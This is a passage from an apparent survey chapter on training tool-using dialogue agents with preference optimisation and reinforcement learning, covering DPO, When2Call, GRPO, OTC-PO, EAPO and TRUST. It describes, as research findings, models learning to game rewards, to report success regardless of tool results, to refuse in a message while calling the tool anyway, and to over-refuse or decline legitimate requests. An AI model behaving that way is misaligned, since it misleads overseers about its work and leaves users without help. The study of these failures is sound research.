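DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), learned to use web search in this way. Human raters chose among four responses, two written with search results and two without, so each choice was also a judgement of whether searching had helped. The researchers also wrote plain-language rules for good dialogue, such as not making threats, and asked raters about each rule separately. One reward model learned the general preferences, and another learned to estimate whether a response broke a rule.

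Sparrow could generate several candidate responses, some with search results and some without, and send the one with the best combined score from both reward models. Preferences and rules therefore shaped what Sparrow wrote and whether it relied on a search. Because the scoring happens after the results arrive, Sparrow doesn't have to predict whether a search will be useful. However, it runs searches it may not use, and the approach would be reckless for write calls.

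For factual questions, the evidence supported Sparrow's answer 78% of the time. When people deliberately tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind considered Sparrow a proof of concept that was not ready for release, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. Chatbots that search the web have since become ordinary products. Current models usually decide whether to search before seeing any results, and they search by writing a tool call.

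### The DPO loss

Sparrow's developers first trained reward models, then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot score well on them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both stages with one loss function, DPO, that trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Suppose developers want a model that earns a high reward without moving far from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best such model is

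$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same conversation, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The remaining expression contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can supply, and training minimises

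$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the conversation so far, including the list of tools.
- $y_w$ is the better response and $y_l$ the worse one. Either can be a tool call or ordinary text.
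- $D$ is the set of training pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before preference training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.
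- $\sigma$ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a customer with two Denver bookings asks the airline's agent to cancel "my Denver flight". The better response asks which one, and the worse response cancels the earlier flight. At the start of training the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training then doubles the probability of the question and halves the probability of the cancellation, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.626. (Researchers have also tried DPO as a remedy for the tool hallucination that can follow training in reasoning.)

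### Training on When2Call

Ross and colleagues designed When2Call so that it could supply such pairs. They began with existing questions, each of which came with a suitable tool and a correct call. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, removed the questions that a well-informed model could answer without a tool. The researchers then made three versions of each remaining question. For a tool that looks up a flight's status from its number and date, the versions might be:

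- **A call is right.** "Is flight 212 on time on 3 May?" The question and its correct call come unchanged from the source.
- **A question is right.** "Is flight 212 on time?" A program chooses a required argument to drop, and Mixtral rewrites the request without it and writes a follow-up question that asks for it.
- **Admitting inability is right.** "Which meals does flight 212 serve on 3 May?" Mixtral reads the tool's description and writes a related question that the tool can't answer, along with a reply that admits this.

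The fourth type, a direct answer, is always wrong here, so every version has one right response and three wrong ones. Mixtral wrote the direct answers under instructions to assume that the assistant knows the facts and to guess anything missing. Ross and colleagues checked 50 of the unanswerable questions by hand and counted nine flaws, such as vague wording.

When2Call trained Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, a model with 8 billion parameters, in three ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on existing sets of tool calls. The second also trained the model to imitate the right responses to When2Call's own training questions. The third followed ordinary fine-tuning with reward-aware preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, using pairs of one right response and one randomly chosen wrong response. To protect the model's ability to make calls, half of the preference data paired a correct call with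 a broken one, which might lack an argument or contain a wrong value.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on When2Call | Preference training on When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hallucination: prefers a call when it has no tools | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Restraint: makes no call when the tools are irrelevant | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |
| Call accuracy: makes the correct call when one is needed | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |

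The last two rows come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Training the model to imitate restraint made it more careful but lowered its call accuracy by almost five points. Preference training made it more careful still, without a similar loss of accuracy. But for a 4-billion-parameter version, call accuracy fell from 57.9% to 51.7% with imitation and recovered only to 54.0% with preference training.

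Results on When2Call's own test questions also show a drawback for the larger model. The table lists how many times it chose the right one of the four responses.

| Right response | Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on When2Call | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the tool | 1,295 | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |
| Ask the user | 1,062 | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| Admit inability | 1,295 | 218 | 520 | 850 |

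Compared with imitation, preference training made the model better only at admitting that it couldn't help. It made the model worse at choosing to call a tool and at choosing to ask the user. The preference-trained model chose to say that it couldn't help on 138 questions where it should have called a tool, compared with 9 after imitation.

Part of this loss may come from the format of the test. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to four ready-made responses, and those probabilities can depend on how the responses are phrased. Ross and colleagues also had the models write their own responses to 300 questions, which GPT-4 Turbo sorted into the four types. The three versions scored 34.8, 57.1 and 66.1 out of 100, with each type weighted equally. GPT-4 Turbo itself, a leading model of 2024, scored 64.6.

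### What a contrast adds

Imitation and preference training respond to different quantities. The imitation loss on an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the response shown, so it does not matter how the model spreads the rest of its probability. Take the customer with two Denver bookings again, and three possible models with invented probabilities:

| Model | Ask which flight | Cancel the earlier one | Decline | Imitation loss | $\log(\text{ask}/\text{cancel})$ |
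|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

A and B have the same imitation loss, although A is four times as likely to cancel a flight without asking. DPO distinguishes them because its loss for a given pair falls as the value in the last column rises. Training on contrasting pairs is useful because it targets the specific mistake that developers want to remove, and can correct it without making the model more timid in general.

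Model C has the lowest DPO loss of the three models, but it usually declines a request when it should ask for clarification. Each preference pair constrains only the two responses in it, so training can raise the probability of a third. Training therefore also needs pairs in which declining is the worse response. Ross and colleagues varied the wrong response in their pairs, but their model still moved towards "unable to answer". A similar shift in probability to a response outside the pair might be one reason, though they did not test for it.

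Their experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of contrast. The preference set had 10,500 questions, against 6,000 for imitation, and only the preference set included broken calls. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, ran a cleaner comparison, using whole conversations. They started with a Llama 3 8B model that had already learned tool calls by imitation, and built 16,794 pairs of conversations from the Glaive set. Both conversations in a pair begin with the same request, and then one goes well and the other badly:

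- If the request is complete, the agent should call at once. In the worse conversation, it asks needless questions or declines.
- If details are missing, the agent should ask for them and then call. In the worse one, it calls with invented values, stops asking too soon or declines.
- If no tool fits, the agent should decline. In the worse one, it calls anyway.

The experiment compared training on both halves of these pairs with imitating only the better halves. The table gives accuracy on a Korean benchmark.

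| Training | Correct calls | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.3% | 63.9% | 82.6% |
| Imitates the better conversations | 45.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| Learns from pairs, basic loss | 85.7% | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| Learns from pairs, full method | 85.7% | 91.7% | 91.3% |

Imitation and the basic loss improved the model's question-asking by the same amount, but imitation nearly halved the rate of correct tool calls. Jung and colleagues suggest that imitation failed to teach the model when to ask a question and when to use a tool. Many of the preference pairs address this directly by marking a question as the worse response to a complete request.

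This is the best evidence here that the contrast itself matters, and a drop of almost 40 points is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller differences are less certain. Jung and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the scores fit a test with 70 calls, 36 questions and 23 refusals, so the starting model and the full method differ by two refusals. In another model of the same size, built by their company, the method raised the score for asking from 69.4% to 83.3% but lowered the score for declining from 91.3% to 82.6%.

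Whole conversations also complicate the loss. The score of a conversation is a sum over the agent's turns, and the better conversation is always longer when the lesson is to ask, and always shorter when the lesson is to decline. The sum would therefore partly reflect length. The full method divides by the total weight of the turns, so that a conversation with $T$ agent turns scores

$$S = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\phi(t,T)}{\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \phi(k,T)} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

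Here $a_t$ is the agent's response at turn $t$, $s_t$ is what it responds to, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives earlier turns more weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and three turns, the weights are 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The loss is $-\log \sigma(S_w - S_l - \rho)$, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the scores of the better and worse conversations, and the margin $\rho$ trains the model to widen the gap between them.

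Preference pairs can't replace demonstrations altogether. When Jung and colleagues skipped the initial imitation stage, Llama 3 8B made only 2.9% of calls correctly. The model had learned which of two conversations was better without first learning to write a call.

### Invoke or skip

Building the pairs described so far requires knowing the right response in advance. This is reasonable when an argument is missing, but often nobody can tell whether a call will help until the agent has tried it. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the outcome to determine which response was right. They studied skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can load or run, such as a checklist for placing a stock order. The agent sees a short description of each skill and gets the full content only if it invokes the skill, so deciding whether to invoke a skill resembles deciding whether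 to call a tool.

They first compared 513 pairs of runs on the same tasks, with skills available in only one run of each pair. Skills turned failure into success in 13.5% of the pairs and success into failure in 8.4%, and made no clear difference in the rest. Judging by their descriptions, the harmful skills were about as relevant to the task as the helpful ones. In one harmful case, a user wanted 100 shares at a price of $150. The agent placed the order correctly without the skill, but with it, the agent looked up the current price, $227.16, used that instead, and ran out of money. When the user later asked to cancel the order, the agent tried to cancel an old one that had already gone through.

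To create training pairs, Chen and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They let the agent work on a task and noted the points where it was most uncertain about its next token.
2. From such a point, they ran the task to the end at least twice, once with the agent made to invoke a skill and once with the agent made to skip it.
3. If only one of the two runs succeeded, they marked it as better. If both succeeded, the shorter one was better. If both failed, they discarded the pair.
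4. They applied the DPO loss to the agent's first three turns after the split, so that training concentrated on the decision itself.

The set also included ordinary pairs of complete runs, one successful and one failed. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 78.9% of the time without skills and 75.8% with them. After three rounds of training, it succeeded 86.7% of the time and used skills 0.44 times per task, down from 2.55. In an experiment with one round, training on pairs of complete runs alone gave a success rate of 75.0%, and training on both kinds of pairs gave 82.8%. A complete run contains dozens of decisions, and its outcome doesn't show which one mattered.

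After training, Qwen3-14B used skills more often on multi-turn function calling (1.01 times per task, up from 0.73), so the training did not simply suppress them. Its success rate there rose from 18.5% to 24.2%. What it learned transferred only partly to customer service. On τ-bench, it scored 48.7% on retail tasks, compared with 45.2% for an untrained model with the same skills, but both scored 34.0% on airline tasks.

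### What the judge can see

Preference training doesn't penalise errors that the raters miss. A rater who reads only the agent's messages can't tell whether "Your flight is cancelled and your refund is on its way" is true, and might well prefer it to an honest reply that the cancellation had failed. A model trained on enough such judgements could learn to report success regardless of what the tool returned. A model may also refuse a request in its message but make the tool call anyway, and the same rater would approve.

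Raters can judge an agent's work better when they see more of the evidence. Sparrow's raters saw the search results and could check whether an answer followed from them. To judge whether an agent cancelled a booking correctly, raters need to see the agent's tool calls, their results and the state of the database. Even then, they might miss a wrong booking number in a long record.

Programs are better suited to this. Chen and colleagues' labels depended on whether the agent completed the task, so a persuasive message didn't help the agent. Their preference for shorter runs also detects wasted steps that a success rate alone doesn't show. One run counted as a success even though the agent, which only had to put a tomato in a microwave, repeatedly invoked a heating skill, put the tomato down elsewhere, and took 18 steps instead of about six.

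The same preference for shorter successful runs could do damage in customer service. An agent that cancels an insured, sick customer's flight without first asking for confirmation leaves the database in the correct state and finishes sooner. A rule that favours the shorter successful run would mark this as the better conversation, and DPO would then train the agent to skip the confirmation. The program would also have to check the required steps, as the code of Li and colleagues does. Whether the agent explained the refund properly is harder to check in code. Sparrow's developers turned to human raters for aims like this, which no program can compute.

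Outcome labels also require an environment that can be reset to an earlier point, so that the agent can try both options. This is possible in a simulated kitchen but not in a real booking system, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't fully capture irreversible effects. An airline could use a copy of its database, but it would also need simulated customers, whose mistakes would make some labels wrong.

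## Learning by reinforcement

Researchers trained dialogue agents by reinforcement well before large language models could call tools. They usually used a simulated customer, because an untrained agent needs far more conversations than real customers would tolerate. Liu and Lane (2017), in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, built a restaurant-finding agent and its customer as two small neural networks. At each turn the agent picked one of 52 actions, which included querying the restaurant database, and earned a reward for progress towards the customer's goal. Imitating recorded dialogues gave it a success rate of 35.3%. Reinforcement learning raised that to about 50%, and to as much as 64.7% when the simulated customer learned too, though part of that further gain may come from the two networks adapting to each other. Zhou, Rokhlenko and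 colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Offline Goal-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning via Policy Gradient*, trained their agent on transcripts instead of a simulator. Their reward deducted points when the agent queried the database too early, too late or never, and added points for each correct argument.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most recent research on training models to use tools builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024. It needs no ready-made pairs of better and worse responses, only a way to score a finished attempt:

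1. The model attempts the same task several times (between 4 and 32 in the experiments below). It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

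If the $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and, like the DPO loss, keeps the model close to a frozen reference copy.

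Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contained a pointless search, training reinforces the search too. Only a comparison with other attempts at the same task can correct this.

The method works well on customer-service tasks that the model can already solve some of the time. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for the three domains of τ²-bench. The model's success rate rose from 45.6% to 67.5% on retail tasks and from 31.0% to 46.5% on airline tasks, but stayed at 36.8% on telecom tasks.

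Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because no attempt is above average and all the advantages are zero. In telecom, the agent often tried to operate the customer's phone tools itself, and kept trying when that failed. If it makes this mistake in every attempt, there is no better attempt to reinforce. To fix this, the researchers let the model consult the grading criteria, rewrite the step that went wrong, and continue from there. The repaired conversation then replaces one of the failed ones in the group, provided that the model could plausibly have written it unaided.

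### How the reward shapes calling

A small example shows how the choice of reward affects how many calls the model makes. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a task it can sometimes solve and four at a task it always fails. The table compares two rewards, one based on correctness alone and one that also subtracts 0.1 for each call.

| Attempt | Reward for correctness | Advantage | Reward minus 0.1 per call | Advantage |
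|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solvable task** | | | | |
| Right, no calls | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.29 |
| Right, three calls | 1 | +1.00 | 0.7 | +0.65 |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | −1.00 | 0.0 | −0.86 |
| Wrong, one call | 0 | −1.00 | −0.1 | −1.08 |
| **Task that every attempt fails** | | | | |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | +1.34 |
| Wrong, one call | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, two calls | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
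| Wrong, three calls | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

With the correctness reward, a right answer with three calls earns the same reward as one with none. The penalty fixes that, but on the other task it gives the highest advantage in the table to the attempt that answered wrongly without trying the tool. Training therefore pushes the model to stop calling on a task that it may well need a tool to solve.

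A smaller penalty does not help. At 0.01 per call, the reward differences and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages for the failed task stay the same.

### Why training leads to over-calling

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) traces excessive tool calls to two causes, one of which is a reward based only on correctness. If calls carry no penalty, the model maximises its expected reward by calling a tool whenever that improves its chance of a right answer, even by one in ten thousand.

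In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter as the tool. During training, the number of rounds of calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 on competition problems held back for testing. The extra calls were not necessarily wasted, because the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, also rose from 10.4% to 40.0%.

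They got better evidence by continuing training with a penalty for calls. A wrong answer scored −1 regardless of the number of calls. A right answer scored 1, minus 0.05 per call for up to 16 calls, so its score was always at least 0.2. This avoids the problem in the example because all the attempts in a failed group get the same reward. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of rounds of calls in brackets. GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems.

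| Model and test | Correctness only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, GSM8K | 94.1% (0.5) | 94.9% (0.1) |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% (3.2) | 59.2% (1.5) |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7% (4.1) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Most of the calls on the word problems were evidently unnecessary. The competition papers have only 30 problems each, so the 7B model's four-point loss on one of them could be noise or could mean that some of its calls there were useful.

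The other cause Zeng and colleagues propose is that models misjudge what they can do without tools. They had each model answer every question 1,024 times without tools, then counted how many calls it made when tools were available. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, and often made none on questions it almost always got wrong. They call this an epistemic illusion, though the experiments with probes of need suggest that a model may have a usable signal of difficulty but not act on it.

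Preference training can reduce unnecessary tool calls without reinforcement learning. Applying DPO to pairs in which the better response used fewer calls cut the rounds of calls by 82.8% in a 32B model that had learned to over-call.

### OTC-PO

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, multiply the reward for correctness by a factor for economy instead of subtracting a penalty. Their method, OTC-PO, has the reward

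$$r = r_{\text{tool}} \times r_{\text{correct}},$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or 0. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, however few calls it took. They also tried adding the two terms, and the model learned to collect reward by calling less without answering correctly, much as the example with four failed attempts would predict.

In the version for GRPO, $r_{\text{tool}}$ compares the number of calls in an attempt, $m$, with $n$, the smallest number that has produced a correct answer to the same question so far in training. When $n$ is at least 1, the published formula simplifies to

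$$r_{\text{tool}} = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right).$$

If the model has answered a question correctly with one call before, a correct answer scores 1 with one call, 0.87 with two, and 0.71 with three. A separate formula covers questions that the model has answered without any calls. The standard therefore varies by question and by model, which fits the finding that models differ in when they need a tool.

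Lucky guesses are the weak point of this scoring. If the model once guesses the right answer to a hard question without searching, $n$ drops to zero, and every properly researched answer to that question scores lower from then on.

Wang and colleagues trained models to answer factual questions using a search engine. The table shows results with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with a second network's estimate instead of a group average. In this version, $r_{\text{tool}}$ depends only on the number of calls in the attempt. NQ contains mostly simple questions, while HotpotQA requires facts from more than one article.

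| Model and test | Correctness only | OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, NQ | 44.9% (3.28 calls) | 44.6% (1.04) |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 38.0% (3.74) | 38.3% (1.46) |
| 3B, NQ | 40.3% (1.74) | 35.5% (1.01) |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 27.9% (1.72) | 26.0% (1.03) |

The 7B model made less than half as many searches with almost no loss of accuracy. The 3B model had fewer unnecessary searches to cut and lost up to five points. With GRPO, both sizes searched less and became more accurate, but Wang and colleagues report that GRPO training tended to collapse early and that their reward delayed this. The gain in accuracy may therefore reflect steadier training more than better decisions. They also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary, so the reward may not explain the whole reduction in searches.

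There are signs of under-calling too. On 2Wiki, an unfamiliar set of questions that require several facts, adding the new reward to GRPO reduced the 7B model's searches from 2.52 to 0.94 per question and its accuracy from 34.0% to 31.1%. Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, criticise research in this area for concentrating on over-calling and neglecting under-calling.

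### EAPO

A model that has learned to call tools by default rarely attempts a task without them, so its training contains little evidence of whether it needed them. To provide that evidence, *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EAPO, a method in which the model attempts each question 16 times, at least twice without tools, so that the results can be compared. In the attempts without tools, the prompt forbids calls and the software refuses to run any.

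EAPO also makes the penalty for extra calls depend on how hard the question is for the model. Let $d$ be the share of the 16 attempts that fail, $c_i$ the number of calls in attempt $i$, and $c_{\min}$ the smallest number of calls in any successful attempt. The attempt's ordinary reward $R_i$ then becomes

$$\tilde{R}_i = \left[d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c_i - c_{\min})}\right] R_i.$$

A correct answer that used two more calls than necessary keeps only 24% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded ($d = 0.125$), but 89% if just two succeeded ($d = 0.875$). The model therefore loses little reward by experimenting with tools on hard questions, and a single lucky guess does much less damage than in OTC-PO.

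The formula has a flaw. A badly formatted attempt has a reward of −1, and multiplying that by a smaller factor brings it closer to zero. On an easy question, a badly formatted attempt with many extra calls therefore gets a smaller penalty than one with few.

In successful attempts, training also gives 1.5 times the usual weight to the tokens the model was least confident about, and in failed attempts to those it was most confident about. This changes how strongly the model learns from each token, but not the penalty for calls.

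Compared with GRPO on nine sets of questions, EAPO improved the average score of Qwen2.5-7B by 7.27% and reduced its calls by 18.33%. The two kinds of task behaved very differently:

| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO score | EAPO score | GRPO calls | EAPO calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (five sets) | 60.2 | 63.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Factual questions (four sets) | 46.8 | 51.6 | 2.87 | 2.08 |

All of the saving came from the factual questions. On GSM8K, the model trained with EAPO still made 1.01 calls per problem and scored 92.0%, although the original model scored 90.2% without tools. EAPO evidently did not teach the model to stop calling the tool on easy arithmetic, possibly because EAPO's tool-free attempts came from a prompt that forbade calls. The model may therefore have learned to do without tools only when told to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks consist mainly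 of hard problems and that a proper test of over-calling needs tasks graded from easy to hard.

The experiments with call penalties use tools that only search or compute, so skipping a call leads at worst to a wrong answer. In a booking system, a call penalty would reward an agent for skipping required steps, as would a preference for shorter successful runs. Under OTC-PO, an agent that already had the booking number and cancelled without looking up the ticket would score 1 if the ticket happened to qualify, while one that looked it up first would score 0.87. An airline using such a penalty would have to exempt the calls its business rules require.

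### TRUST

Penalising calls doesn't train an agent to ask the user or admit that it can't help. Zhou and colleagues, who wrote the four-way choice as a function, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on that choice directly. They used GRPO with examples from When2Call and rewarded the model for picking the right action. They then repeated the training with a modified reward they call TRUST.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | TRUST |
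|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on When2Call | 69.4% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| Tool hallucination | 41.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| False direct answers | 17.1% | 24.8% | 5.1% |
| ToolSandbox score | 52.9 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| Multi-turn tasks, Berkeley leaderboard | 52.0 | 22.8 | 49.6 |

Ordinary GRPO almost eliminated invented tools, but the model more often made up an answer instead. It also became too cautious for longer tasks. On ToolSandbox, it got better at recognising when information was missing, but much worse at finishing tasks it had the means to finish. A developer who measured only how often the model invented tools would have judged the training very successful.

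Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of useful uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by perplexity. For a response $z$ with $|z|$ tokens in state $s$, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(z \mid s) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{j=1}^{|z|} \log p(z_j \mid s, z_{<j})\right),$$

where $z_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before $z_j$. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to an average probability (a geometric mean) of one half.

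Before training, the model's wrong decisions tended to have higher perplexity than its right ones, so a developer could have used high perplexity as a warning. After ordinary GRPO, the model was confident in both, and the overlap between the two perplexity distributions rose from 34.50% to 70.21%. The paper's introduction describes these figures as the proportion of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty, but the calculation measures overlap. Either way, confidence had become a much poorer guide to whether the model was right. With TRUST, the overlap was 35.29%.

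The modified reward includes a margin, $m$, which is the average perplexity of the group's wrong decisions minus that of its right ones. A logistic function turns the margin into a coefficient between 0 and 1:

$$c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{0.1}\right), \qquad R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + c\,R_{\text{action}}.$$

If the wrong decisions have a perplexity 0.2 higher than the right ones, $c$ is 0.88. If the two are equal, it is 0.5, and if the wrong ones are lower by 0.2, it is 0.12. $R_{\text{action}}$ is 3 for the right action, 2 for confusing a direct answer with a tool call or a question with an admission of inability, and 1 for any other mistake. (Oddly, this gives partial credit for answering directly when a call was right, which is one of the failures that TRUST targets.)

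The formula is meant to push wrong decisions towards higher uncertainty and right ones towards lower, but it is not obvious that it does. The coefficient $c$ is the same for every attempt in a group, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so $c$ would cancel out if $R_{\text{action}}$ were the only term. Because the reward also has terms for the format and the answer, $c$ changes how much the choice of action counts relative to them. Removing $c$ lowered accuracy on When2Call from 80.8% to 72.5%, so it does make a difference in practice, but the reason may not be the one the researchers give.

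Labelling the right choice at every turn of a long conversation would be laborious, so a larger model, Qwen3-235B, reads the whole conversation and selects at most two key turns where the decision matters most. For each one, it records the right action, a reason and a suitable response. Most turns in such data are tool calls, so the model's instructions include a running count of the labels and a rule to favour the rarer actions when several turns are equally useful. In the Denver conversation, a good key turn would be the one after the lookup, labelled ASK, because the agent must find out why the customer is cancelling.

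The total reward for a conversation is a score for completing the task, based on a checklist, plus the TRUST reward at each key turn. Zhou and colleagues compared this with the checklist alone on an 8-billion-parameter model:

- Accuracy on When2Call rose from 43.8% to 62.3%.
- The ToolSandbox score rose from 61.2 to 68.3.
- Tool hallucination fell from 75.4% to 49.9%, which is still very high.

The last figure may be partly due to the labels. Qwen3-235B, which produced them, itself scored only 42.3% on When2Call, with a tool hallucination rate of 83%. Labelling is easier than deciding whether to call a tool, because the labeller can see how the conversation turned out, but a model with those results is a questionable source of correct answers.

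### The Reasoning Trap

In TRUST's experiments, ordinary GRPO reduced tool hallucination, but Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that GRPO can also increase it. They wrote questions that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged whether the tested model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

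Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on tasks that require tools. One had to write out its reasoning before each action, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward function and other settings were the same.

| Model | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
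| Trained to think, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Think, then act, followed by DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The model with the thinking step invented tools far more often, but this doesn't show that reasoning itself was the cause. That model also learned far more from its training, as the last column shows, and it might have invented more tools because it had learned more thoroughly to use them. A fairer comparison would stop training the two versions at the same reward.

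Yin and colleagues answer part of this objection. They also trained the model to reason about GSM8K problems, which involve no tools, and tool hallucination still rose as training went on. They also ruled out a general decline in following instructions, because the model that learned to think before acting lost only 2.6 points on one standard test of this skill and 1.4 on another.

Telling the model not to use tools that it hadn't been given barely helped, lowering the hallucination rate in the test without tools from 90.2% to 87.5%. DPO helped much more. It trained the model to prefer an honest admission to an invented tool, and a correct call to an unnecessary refusal. This removed about three fifths of the increase in hallucination in that test, but also about half of the model's gain in usefulness. The researchers call this trade-off fundamental, but they tested only one set of pairs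 and applied it after reinforcement learning had already increased hallucination. A better mixture of tasks during reinforcement learning might therefore avoid much of the loss.

Reinforcement learning amplifies whatever earns reward, so a model rewarded only for using tools isn't trained to recognise when to do without them. The results from TRUST are consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train a model that also reasons before it acts, yet tool hallucination fell from 41.5% to 5.7%. Their training data included requests that no available tool could satisfy, and the model was rewarded for recognising them.

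### From small models to leading ones

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on one or two kinds of task. The reward arithmetic applies to models of any size because it depends only on the scores in a group. But leading models may over-call or invent tools to a different degree, because their developers train them on a far broader mixture of tasks.

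Over-calling carries over to some extent. Zeng and colleagues tested leading models of the time on the GSM8K problems, with an optional Python interpreter. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without the tool.

| Model | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 |
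| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| ReTool-32B, trained by reinforcement for tool use | 3.09 | 2.90 |

GPT-5.2 rarely called the tool, but did so twice as often on hard problems as on easy ones. Gemini 3 Pro called it almost as often when it didn't need to as when it did, and its accuracy on the easy problems fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when the tool was available. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers chose the easy problems by their scores without the tool, and unusually lucky scores tend not to repeat. But with a starting score of 98%, this can explain only a small part of the drop. Leading models can therefore also make unnecessary calls, though none of the three came near the research model's three calls per problem. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the later GPT-5.5 still searched on many prompts when it shouldn't have.

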